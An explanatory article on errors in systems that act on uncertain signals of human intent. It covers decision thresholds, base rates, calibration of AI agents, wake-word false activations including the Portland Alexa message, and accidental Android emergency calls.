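# The safety of AI agents that act on uncertain signals of human intent

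## From a signal to an action: errors, base rates and thresholds

Many AI systems act on a guess about what a person wants. A smart speaker starts recording when it detects its wake word, a powered prosthetic leg changes its gait in response to muscle activity, and a coding agent (a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands) turns a loosely worded request into a long series of changes. Each system measures an *intent signal*, which is anything it treats as evidence of what a person wants, such as speech, a button press, muscle or brain activity, or text. Because the signal can be misleading, safety depends on how often the system guesses wrong, what a wrong guess causes, and whether anyone can still stop or reverse the result. The mathematics for analyzing these risks comes from statistics and decision theory, and most of it is much older than the systems.

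### The chain, in an email program

LookOut, a scheduling assistant described in Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), shows each step from a signal to its consequence. The Microsoft Research program ran on top of the Outlook mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut used its header, subject and body to compute the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. The text of the message was the intent signal, and the classifier that turned it into a probability was the *decoder*. A decision rule then compared the probability with fixed thresholds to select whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The consequence was either a few saved clicks or an unwanted window on top of whatever the user was reading.

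Such a chain can go wrong in three ways. In a *false activation*, the system acts although the person intended no action, as when a newsletter that mentions a date causes the calendar to open. In a *missed command*, the system does nothing although the person intended an action. In a *substitution*, the system carries out a different action from the one the person intended. LookOut had to interpret "tomorrow" in a message written yesterday as today; an error would put the meeting on the wrong day. Substitutions can be harder to notice than false activations, because the user was expecting the system to act.

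Horvitz's analysis covers four outcomes, depending on whether the user has the goal and whether the system acts. Two of these are errors, the false activation and the missed command. The analysis does not cover substitution, which needs separate treatment wherever a decoder chooses among several actions. LookOut had a partial defence against substitution. If the program could not identify a specific day and time, it displayed the most relevant week or month and left the rest to the user.

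### Base rates and precision

How often each error occurs depends on both the decoder and how often people want the action. For a detector that watches for one event, here the wish to schedule something, the *miss rate* m is the share of cases with the event that it fails to flag. The *false-alarm rate* f is the share of cases without the event that it flags anyway. The *base rate* b is the share of all the cases it judges in which the event occurs. The user notices *precision*, the share of the detector's flags that are right.

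Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives precision from the other three numbers. A fraction b of all cases contain the event, and the detector flags a fraction 1 − m of them, so correct flags make up b(1 − m) of all cases. The remaining fraction 1 − b do not contain the event, and the detector flags a fraction f of those. Therefore

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

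Suppose the user wants to schedule something after 1% of messages, and the detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 that precede scheduling and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 16% of its 590 flags are therefore correct. Although the detector classifies 95% of messages correctly, a program that acted on every flag would interrupt its user about five times for each time it helped.

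Even if the detector caught all 100 relevant messages, precision would rise only to 17%. Lowering the false-alarm rate would improve precision far more, because that rate applies to the 9,900 irrelevant messages.

| Base rate | Precision with 5% false alarms | Precision with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 50% | 98% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |

(The detector catches 95% of events throughout.)

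Computer security researchers met this problem early because attacks are rare among network events. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that useful intrusion detection needs a very low false-alarm rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors two decades later still raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless events, and rarely on as few as 0.1%. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) applies Axelsson's medical illustration to the detection of malicious commands. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it has a 1% false-positive rate. Even if the test finds every sick person, only about one positive result in a hundred is correct. When the researchers checked their own models, they found far more false positives than they expected,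 and later traced the excess to the base rate.

This mistake is easy to make because events are seldom as common in real use as they are in test sets. The detector in the example has a precision of 95% on a test set that is half events and half non-events, but only 16% in use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision as a measure for rare events, but notes that it misleads if the test data inflate their frequency. Horvitz's team trained the first LookOut classifier on about 1,000 messages, split evenly between those relevant to the calendar and those that weren't, a balance few inboxes have.

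### When to act

Whether a system should act depends on the harm each kind of error would do, not just on the system's precision. The security researchers who found so many false positives still preferred them to missed attacks, provided that human analysts were there to sift the alerts. Smoke alarms are likewise designed to miss few fires, even if that means more false alarms.

Let p be the probability, given the signal, that the person intends the action. Let c_w be the cost of a wrong action, and c_m the cost of wrongly doing nothing, and count correct behaviour as free. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c_w. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p·c_m. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)c_w < p·c_m, which rearranges to

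p > c_w / (c_w + c_m)

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a false activation is relative to a missed command. It is 50% when the two are equally bad, 90% when a false activation is nine times as bad, and 10% when a missed command is nine times as bad. In the email example, a flag means a 16% chance of intent, so acting on every flag is worthwhile only if a missed command is more than about five times as bad as a false activation. That seems unlikely for a calendar window but may well be true for a fall detector.

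Horvitz derived the rule with utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is, in place of costs. The utilities of acting and of not acting are each a straight line in p, and the threshold is the value of p where the lines cross. Here c_w is the utility lost by acting when the user does not have the goal, and c_m is the utility lost by not acting when the user does. Both depend on the user's situation. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted interruption does more harm, so the threshold should rise. If the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm, so the threshold should fall.

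The same threshold appears in proposals for testing language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes exam instructions under which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, for some stated confidence t. Substituting c_w = t/(1 − t) and c_m = 1 into the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. At t = 90%, a mistake loses nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Training models to follow such instructions has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier training method that put the confidence target in the prompt but failed to produce different behaviour at different targets, and proposes a new method to fix this.

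An agent that chooses among several actions can make a substitution error, doing one thing when the user wanted another. Suppose the decoder assigns 50% to "accept the meeting", 40% to "decline it" and 10% to no wish at all. The probability that the user wants something is 90%, which clears a high threshold, but the most likely action is right only half the time. A rule for several actions therefore has to compare the expected loss from each one. The loss from a substitution usually includes the work of undoing the wrong action and then doing the right one.

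### Asking

A system that declines to act, whether it halts or asks, is *abstaining*. Asking deserves its own place in the calculation because it costs something even when all goes well. Let c_a be the cost of a question, and suppose for now that the person always answers correctly. Asking then costs c_a whatever the person wants. It beats doing nothing when c_a < p·c_m, and it beats acting when c_a < (1 − p)c_w. Asking is therefore best in a middle band:

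c_a / c_m < p < 1 − c_a / c_w

If a wrong action carries a penalty of 9, a missed command 3 and a question 1, the system should wait when the probability that the person intended the command is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 89%, and act when it is higher. If the penalty for a question rises to 2, the system should ask only between 67% and 78%. At 2.25, the two thresholds meet at 75%, which is also the threshold for acting when the system can't ask. If the penalty is higher than 2.25, the system should never ask.

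Horvitz added this scheme to LookOut. Asking users who do not want the service annoys them less than acting would, and asking users who do want it is a little worse than simply providing it. On a graph, the line for asking therefore lies above the lines for acting and not acting in the middle, and two thresholds replace the single one. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. If a busy user ignored a question, the program waited for a time that depended on the probability of intent and then withdrew.

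Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, extend the result to any finite list of responses whose values are straight lines in p. The best policy picks the response with the highest line at each probability, so it can switch only where two lines cross. A response whose line is never highest drops out, as asking does at 2.25 units. The paper also adds a hard limit that the cost formula lacks. No expected benefit makes an unauthorized action eligible, although a question that requests permission may still be. This limit seems right for anything with serious consequences, because nearly any action passes a cost-benefit test if someone enters a large enough benefit.

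People also sometimes give useless or wrong answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) models this with a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The correct repair costs 1 unit. A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair, in effect a substitution, and adds 10 units. A question costs 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. At 40%, acting costs 7.0 units on average and asking costs 5.4; at 80%, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. The threshold rises to 82% if a question costs only 1 unit and falls to 24% if it costs 6. At 10 units, the robot should never ask.

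Pathak and Krishna then gave the same choice to six open vision-language models of modest size. None properly adjusted how often it asked to the stated penalty for asking, and three asked in every episode whatever the penalty. Without asking, four of the models did no better than always guessing the most common cause. After a single answer, they were right 70% to 81% of the time, about as often as the person they asked. The benefit depended on how the reply was worded. When it described what a bystander would have seen, without naming the cause as the robot's menu did, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. A system can therefore misread the answer to a question, just as it can misread other signals of intent.

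*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either keep searching for it or submit a question to a busy human. The best policy is to ask after a set number of failed searches, and that number rises with the fee for a question. In one worked example, the agent asks immediately when the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

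A tentative action can also reveal what the user wanted, as a question would, if the user can see the result and easily correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts that information as part of the action's value. This advantage disappears when the action is final. An easy undo therefore lowers the threshold for acting, because it reduces c_w and lets the system learn from the correction.

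### Calibration

Every threshold so far assumes that p is a real probability. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

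Suppose a wrong action does 9 units of harm and a missed command does 1, so the threshold for acting is 90%. A decoder reports 95%, and the system acts. If cases with that score reflect intent only 60% of the time, the expected harm from acting is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 units, compared with 0.6 from doing nothing. The system applied the threshold correctly, but its choice had six times the expected harm of the alternative.

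The base rate is again a common source of such errors. Suppose a classifier was trained on a sample like LookOut's, in which half the messages need the calendar, and it gives a new message an 80% chance of needing it. Those are odds of 4 to 1, based on starting odds of 1 to 1. If only one message in twenty in the actual inbox needs the calendar, the starting odds are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a theorem on how to change the share of negative examples in the training set so that the classifier makes the best decisions when some errors are worse than others.

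Language-model agents state far too much confidence in their work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked the same underlying models to review each result and estimate its chance of being correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of its results were correct. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These estimates concern success at a task, not what a user wanted, and newer models have since replaced all three. But a system that accepted any result rated at least 70% likely to be correct would have accepted most of the failures.

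Rescaling a model's confidence estimates after the fact can improve their calibration without helping the model tell good work from bad. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. However, the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the extreme case of a predictor that always outputs the base rate, which is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about any particular case. A threshold needs confidence that is calibrated and also differs between right and wrong guesses. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agents' confidence was of some use for ranking cases, but was too high throughout to serve as a probability without recalibration.

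Pathak and Krishna's experiment shows that a sound rule for when to ask can fail if the model's confidence is unreliable. They told the models to ask exactly when their chance of being right was below the computed threshold. One model, Cosmos-Reason2, reported 100% confidence on every grasp failure. It asked on only 11% of episodes, although its accuracy was so low that it should have asked on all of them under the default settings. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy, not the model's own confidence. Conformal prediction similarly sets the threshold from a sample of past cases.

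### Errors over many steps

An agent that carries out a long task makes many guesses in a row. If each step is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the probability that all n steps are right is pⁿ. At 98% accuracy per step, an agent completes twenty steps without error about 67% of the time. To raise that to 95%, it needs about 99.7% accuracy per step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to calculate the length of task that an agent completes with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. When p is close to 1, a small gain in accuracy per step therefore greatly increases that length. The paper assumes that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

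How often a multi-step task succeeds depends heavily on whether errors at different steps are independent. If each of twenty steps is right in 98% of runs, the whole task could succeed in anywhere from 60% to 98% of runs. The rate is 60% if no run contains more than one error, because the errors then spoil as many runs as possible. It is 98% if all the errors fall in the same runs, which is roughly what happens when an agent misunderstands the instruction at the start and does everything consistently wrong. Similarly, adding a second confirmation as a safeguard multiplies the risk down only if it does not fail on the same inputs as the first.

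Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a simple task in which a model looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. They edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. But accuracy held steady in versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

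But an agent that notices and fixes its errors is less likely to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple probability model of a run. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without any recovery, about one run in ten has avoided failure after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of noticing and fixing the error, about six in ten have. Real agents seem to miss most of their chances to recover. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

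Researchers still dispute whether the risk of failure per step rises or falls during a long task. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fits the data, which would give each agent a half-life. In February 2026, Ord abandoned this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the rate falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves of success against task length cannot establish such a fall, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even when the risk within each task is constant. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk per step and half a 10% risk, the average risk among runs still going drops from 5.5% to about 2.2% after twenty steps, because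 most of the hard tasks have failed by then. In Zhao's experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. A success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too optimistic even as an input to the multiplication.

### How much testing shows that an error is rare

The thresholds and the multiplication both require very small error rates, and demonstrating a very small rate takes many trials. Suppose a system runs n trials without an error. If its true error rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^n. Setting that probability equal to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So n trials without an error put the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, since any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95%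 of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule of three when reporting series of keyhole operations with no serious injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, the absence of injuries was compatible with a true risk of anywhere from 0.4% to 12%. The rule works well above about 30 trials and is tolerable even at 20, where it gives 15% against an exact 14%.

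For the email detector, a precision of about 90% at a base rate of 1% required a false-alarm rate near 0.1%. To support that figure, a tester needs to run the detector on about 3,000 messages that do not call for the calendar and see no false alarms. A single false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 50% more messages to support the same figure. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand messages from one person's inbox provide rather little evidence about the false-alarm rate in anyone else's.

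The bound is a worst case, and treating it as an estimate causes errors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues, from a Bayesian view, that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when used in a later decision, and that it is better to use all the available knowledge about the likely rate. For example, if the upper bound for false activations goes into the cost threshold formula as though it were the expected rate, the system may stay idle when it ought to help. Combining bounds adds to the problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the result is then more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. If each of twenty steps passed 300 trials without error, the upper bound on each step's error rate is 1%, and multiplying the corresponding 99% success rates gives only 82% for the whole task. Three hundred error-free runs of the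 whole task would support a figure of 99%, without assuming that the steps fail independently.

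## Smart speakers that answer when nobody called

A smart speaker's microphone picks up most of what people say in a room, and hardly any of it is a command. To find the commands, the device runs a detector for a *wake word*, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", and treats the speech that follows as a request. A false activation, which engineers call a false wake or a false accept, occurs when the detector mistakes another sound for the wake word. The device then records people who were talking to one another and may act on what they say.

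### Detecting a wake word

The detector has to run all day on a cheap processor, so it is small. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained access to the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo and found that its model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes. The Echo's detector scores each sound between 0 and 1 and accepts it as the wake word if the score is above 0.57. While the device is playing music or on a call, the threshold drops to 0.43, presumably because the extra noise lowers the scores of real wake words.

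Once the detector accepts a sound as the wake word, a light comes on and the Echo starts sending audio to Amazon, beginning about half a second before that sound. A larger model in the cloud then checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, a command from the cloud stops the upload, usually within one or two seconds. If it also detects the wake word, ten or more seconds of speech can reach Amazon. Amazon added this check in 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft had one too.

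The first detector should be permissive, because any command it misses never reaches the larger model. The larger model can be strict. Apple uses a similar cascade for Siri, in which an always-on, low-power detector is followed by a more precise checker, a system that identifies the speaker, and an analysis of the whole utterance to reject false triggers. *Multi-Task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection* describes a two-stage design in which larger models re-score the audio that the small detector flagged.

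Engineers measure the two kinds of error in different units. Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* reports misses as a fraction of the times the user said "Hey Siri", but false accepts per hour of audio. Phrases such as "are you serious" or "in Syria today" can set off a false accept. The false-alarm rate defined in the previous section requires a number of trials, and continuous sound doesn't divide naturally into trials. The test procedure in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), for example, scores a 1.5-second window every tenth of a second, or 36,000 overlapping windows per hour. A single confusing phrase can push several neighbouring windows over the threshold, so the procedure merges them into one event. Scoring half as many windows would roughly double the false-alarm rate per window without making any difference to the user. The researchers therefore chose a threshold that allowed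 at most 0.5 false alarms per hour.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit over Alexa recordings, includes some figures for real homes. An Alexa device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, or roughly once per second. About one decision in a million is a false wake, which fits the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three per device per month. About 1% of all recordings come from false wakes.

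These numbers work out to about 240 recordings per device per month, so only about one decision in 10,000 involves a genuine call. At that base rate, even the 0.1% false-alarm rate that worked well for the email detector would wake the speaker by mistake about 80 times a day. A rate of 2.4 false wakes a month is also hard to demonstrate in a laboratory, because by the rule of three, a tester would have to play about 900 hours of representative household sound without a false wake.

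### The experiments of 2020

Two research groups measured false wakes independently of the manufacturers in 2019 and 2020. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television to speakers running Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. The material came from 12 series and contained over a million words. They used a camera to detect the lights that show a device is active, and searched the subtitles to exclude cases in which a character had said the wake word. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain.

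The study's best-known result, 0.95 misactivations per hour (1.43 per 10,000 words), came from its worst case, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during the teen drama *Riverdale*. Over all 12 series, the most error-prone device in the American tests was the Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Cortana. It had 54 distinct misactivations in two rounds, or one every two and a half to five hours, depending on how many occurred in both rounds. Television also has much more talk per hour than most homes, which are silent for much of the day.

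The median misactivation lasted at most 4 seconds on any device, but one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds on Apple's HomePod, 9 on the Google Home Mini and 8 on one version of the Echo Dot. That is long enough to capture a private remark. Some triggers resembled the wake word, such as "pickle" for "Echo", while others resembled it only loosely, such as "I care about" for "Alexa". Foreign or unclear speech seemed to cause more misactivations. Most misactivations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs with the same audio.

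Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers on television, news and speech-research recordings. Each of the 13 main English samples lasted 24 hours. The researchers replayed every suspected trigger ten times to confirm it, which may be why their triggers for Amazon and Google devices were more repeatable than those Dubois and colleagues found. Cortana had 197 accidental triggers, compared with 99 for "Alexa", 57 for "Amazon", 16 for "OK Google" and 8 for "Hey Siri". Six hours of noise without speech produced no triggers, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke Alexa.

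The cloud check varied greatly in effectiveness. The cloud model also accepted about half of the sounds that had wrongly triggered the small detector, depending on the wake word, but Microsoft's accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197. Cortana's small detector was therefore by far the most permissive, but its cloud model compensated. The proportions are approximate because the researchers inferred most of these results from how long the light stayed on.

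Even a perfect wake-word detector would sometimes activate when nobody wanted it to. The news recordings contained the word "Amazon" 62 times, always referring to the company or the rainforest. Schönherr and colleagues excluded such cases because the device had recognized the word correctly, even though nobody was addressing it. The wake word is only evidence of intent, and it is weak evidence in a household where someone is named Alexa.

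### Checking after transcription

Modern speech recognition can hide a false wake. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) explains that a line of television dialogue that resembles the wake word may produce a clean, sensible transcript, which the assistant then acts on. The recognizer sometimes also converts unclear sound into the nearest valid phrase, so the text that reaches the assistant contains little sign that the sound was ambiguous.

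Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung had a language model judge whether each activation was intentional, using the transcript, features of the sound and the state of the device. They tested it on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 were false wakes. When the system suppressed only activations that the model rated unintentional with at least 90% confidence, it suppressed 25% of the false wakes. They then added a memory of patterns from users' past reactions, such as saying "stop" or repeating a command. This raised the share to 41%, although the test included some of the interactions the patterns came from. The improved system still suppressed 2% of genuine commands recorded in clean audio and 6.5% of those with noise or other difficulties.

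False wakes made up more than a third of that test set. If they make up 1% of recordings, as in the Alexa case, 10,000 recordings contain 100 false wakes and 9,900 commands. The check would stop about 41 of the false wakes and block between 200 and 640 of the commands, or 5 to 16 commands for every false wake it stops. That is too many for questions about the weather, but it may be acceptable for sending messages or buying things, where a false activation does far more harm than a request to repeat the command.

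Larger models are not necessarily better at telling intended speech from unintended speech. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a German-language smartwatch assistant for elderly and chronically ill people. It has no wake word. The microphone opens when the user touches the screen or when the assistant starts an exchange, for example to remind the user to drink. Even so, 71% of the 3,030 distinct utterances the assistant failed to understand were unintended, often fragments of background talk. A simple classifier built on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) separated intended from unintended utterances with 91% accuracy. The best of the three small language models tested reached 89%. Another, when given examples in its prompt, classified nearly four in five of the unintended utterances as intended.

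Some newer designs drop the wake word and try to tell from the sound of speech whether it is addressed to the device. The most common false trigger for the system in *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) is a television character asking another character a question, because the intonation closely resembles that of a person questioning the device.

### The Portland message

In May 2018, an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. The woman, who gave only her first name, Danielle, described the incident in KIRO 7's *Woman says her Amazon device recorded private conversation* (2018). One of her husband's employees had phoned from Seattle and urged them to unplug their Alexa devices. The couple did not believe him until he mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors.

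Amazon's statement describes four misreadings in a row. The Echo woke when a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa". The system then interpreted the conversation that followed as a "send message" request. The Echo asked aloud, "To whom?", and the system matched what people said next to a name in the contact list. Finally, the Echo spoke the name and asked whether it was right, and the system interpreted more background conversation as "right". Amazon called these events unlikely and said it was looking for ways to make them even less likely.

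The question about the recipient and the request for confirmation should have let the couple stop the message. But Danielle said the device never audibly warned her that it was about to send anything, which conflicts with Amazon's account. The family had Amazon devices in every room, so the Echo may have asked its questions where nobody noticed them. The system treated speech that wasn't directed at it as a reply.

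### Why the errors came together

If the four steps are independent, their small error rates can be multiplied, and such an incident looks almost impossible. Suppose that a random piece of conversation has a one-in-1,000 chance of sounding like a "send message" request, the same chance of sounding like a contact's name, and the same chance of sounding like a "yes". The combined chance is one unwanted message per billion false wakes. The plaintiffs in the Alexa lawsuit cite evidence of hundreds of millions of false wakes since the product's launch. With 300 million, the expected number of unwanted messages would be 0.3.

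The correct calculation uses the probability of each error given that all the earlier ones have already happened:

P(message) = P(wake) × P(command | wake) × P(name | wake, command) × P(yes | wake, command, name)

Suppose a false wake is still followed by a false command one time in 1,000, but a false command is then followed by a false name one time in 20, and a false name by a false "yes" one time in three. That would produce one message per 60,000 false wakes, or 5,000 messages in 300 million false wakes. These probabilities are invented, and Amazon has not said how often such messages occurred. But two plausible changes can raise the estimate more than 16,000-fold.

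One reason for the higher probabilities is that every check used the same conversation. If the speech was muffled, distant or in an accent that the system handled badly, it probably remained so a few seconds later. The couple also kept talking, which gave each step new sounds to misinterpret. Schönherr and colleagues found this dependence in real devices, where a cloud model accepted about half of the sounds that had wrongly triggered the Echo. The cloud model must accept ordinary background speech far less often than that, or it would be useless. It accepted so many of these sounds because a sound close enough to "Alexa" to trigger one model is more likely to trigger the other.

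Each misreading also changed what the system had reason to expect next. Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a sound is five times as likely to occur if someone is saying "right" to the device as if nobody is. If the system initially assigns a 1% probability to that answer, the sound raises it only to about 5%, and the system should ignore the sound. If the system has just asked for confirmation and assigns an 80% probability, the same sound raises it to about 95%. The 80% estimate is reasonable if a person began the exchange but far too high after a false wake, and nothing in the exchange itself shows which happened.

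Amazon's statement does not explain how Alexa sets its expectations, but other systems show the same effect. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* describes a user who speaks to the device, then turns to another person and says "do it again". If the system's record of the recent exchange does not fade fast enough, it may treat the remark as another command. Asking for a name also limits how a system can interpret what it hears next. A contact's name is rare in ordinary speech, but a recognizer that looks for the best match in a contact list may find one in almost anything.

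### What an independent confirmation needs

A confirmation is useful to the extent that a "yes" is more likely when the person wants the action than when the whole exchange has been a mistake. A "yes" multiplies the odds that the person intended the action by the ratio of those two probabilities. If genuine users confirm 95% of the time and background talk produces a false "yes" half the time, the odds rise only 1.9-fold. If the confirmation is instead a tap on a phone, and the chance of an accidental tap within the allowed time is one in 1,000, the odds rise 950-fold. The smartwatch study shows that touch also has false activations, but a conversation about floors does not make them more likely.

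Independent confirmation therefore needs a signal that the earlier mistake is unlikely to produce. The device could ask for a button press, a tap on a phone screen, or a spoken phrase that people seldom use, such as a random number it has just read out. Repeating the number also helps to show that the person heard the question, whereas a reply of "right" does not. Without a clear answer, the system should do nothing. A short delay before sending a message, with a visible option to cancel, would also help if someone is looking at the screen.

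Checking who is speaking offers limited protection. It could stop a television from completing a command that a resident began, but if the same resident had said both the false wake word and the false "right" in Portland, a perfect speaker check would have approved both. Real checks also make many errors because a wake word is only a brief sample of a voice. The system proposed in *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) rejected about 92% of the inputs it should have ignored, but also about 9% of commands from the person who had said the wake word.

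### Lawsuits over accidental recordings

Apple and Google have both settled class actions over accidental recordings, and both deny wrongdoing. Apple agreed to pay $95 million over unintended Siri activations. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated that a loss at trial could cost Apple about $1.5 billion. TechRepublic's *$95M Payout* reports that payments of up to $20 per device began on January 23, 2026. Google's $68 million settlement won final approval on October 13, 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of the devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations Google Assistant recorded by mistake about $2 to $10.

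The case against Amazon continues, although the court dismissed the consumer-protection claim in March 2026, partly because Amazon had disclosed that false wakes occur. The plaintiffs asked the judge in April to reinstate the claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. The court did let three people who lived with an Alexa device that someone else had registered pursue wiretapping claims over false wakes. It reasoned that a person who gives Alexa a command consents to a recording of that command, but that this does not extend to household conversation never meant for a device. Amazon argues that it did not intend those recordings. The question for trial is whether they can count as intentional when Amazon sold the devices knowing that about one recording in a hundred would be a mistake.

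## Phones and chatbots that call for help on a person's behalf

An Android phone with Emergency SOS switched on treats five quick presses of the power button as a request to call the emergency services. Google designed the feature for people who can't unlock their phone or dial a number, so the signal has to be simple. But a phone moving around in a pocket or handbag can produce the same signal. False activations take up the time of emergency operators and sometimes police patrols.

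### The surge of 2023

The feature arrived with Android 12 in 2021, but phone makers distribute Android updates at their own pace. According to The Next Web, the feature reached enough British users to become a national problem only in 2023. On 17 June 2023, the National Police Chiefs' Council warned that the emergency services were receiving record numbers of 999 calls, and said it believed an Android update was one significant cause. Many were silent calls, with nobody heard on the line. Devon and Cornwall Police received 169 silent calls between midnight and 7 p.m. one Sunday, and told the BBC that each takes about 20 minutes to deal with, which adds up to about 56 hours of work. The force did not say how many of the 169 calls came from Android phones.

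Operators can't ignore a silent call, because the caller may be hurt or hiding. Cleveland Police say they have a duty to call back everyone who dials 999 and does not speak. In Minnesota, if a call-taker can't confirm that a call was an accident, police may go to check. *Attorney General Ellison urges Google to resolve issue* (2023), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, describes thousands of extra accidental calls a month in Minneapolis and hundreds a day in Anoka County. Attorney General Keith Ellison asked the chief executive of Google's parent company for an immediate fix in a letter.

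Google said publicly that manufacturers control how the feature works on their own phones. Silicon UK's *Android Feature ‘Behind Deluge’ Of 999 Calls* reports that Google gave manufacturers guidance, said it expected them to issue updates shortly, and advised users who still had the problem to switch the feature off for a couple of days. Some phones had no setting to switch it off.

The phones in Minnesota already gave their owners a few seconds to cancel, but this did not prevent the surge, presumably because someone who hasn't noticed the button being pressed is unlikely to notice a countdown either. Google later added a step to its Personal Safety app that required users to touch and hold an on-screen button for three seconds after the five presses, according to Bonggolto in *Android's Emergency SOS mishap is now a thing of the past*.

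Google now lets users choose whether they must touch and hold an icon or whether the phone acts after a five-second countdown, and the phone can also sound an alarm before it calls (Android, 2026). Users have to set the feature up first, and it does not work in airplane mode or with Battery Saver on. The City of Calgary's *Review your phone’s emergency settings to reduce accidental calls to 9-1-1* estimates that accidental calls at times make up as much as 20% of the more than 3,000 calls the city's operators receive each day. It lists the five-press shortcut on iPhones and many Android phones as one cause.

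### Twenty false calls for every real one

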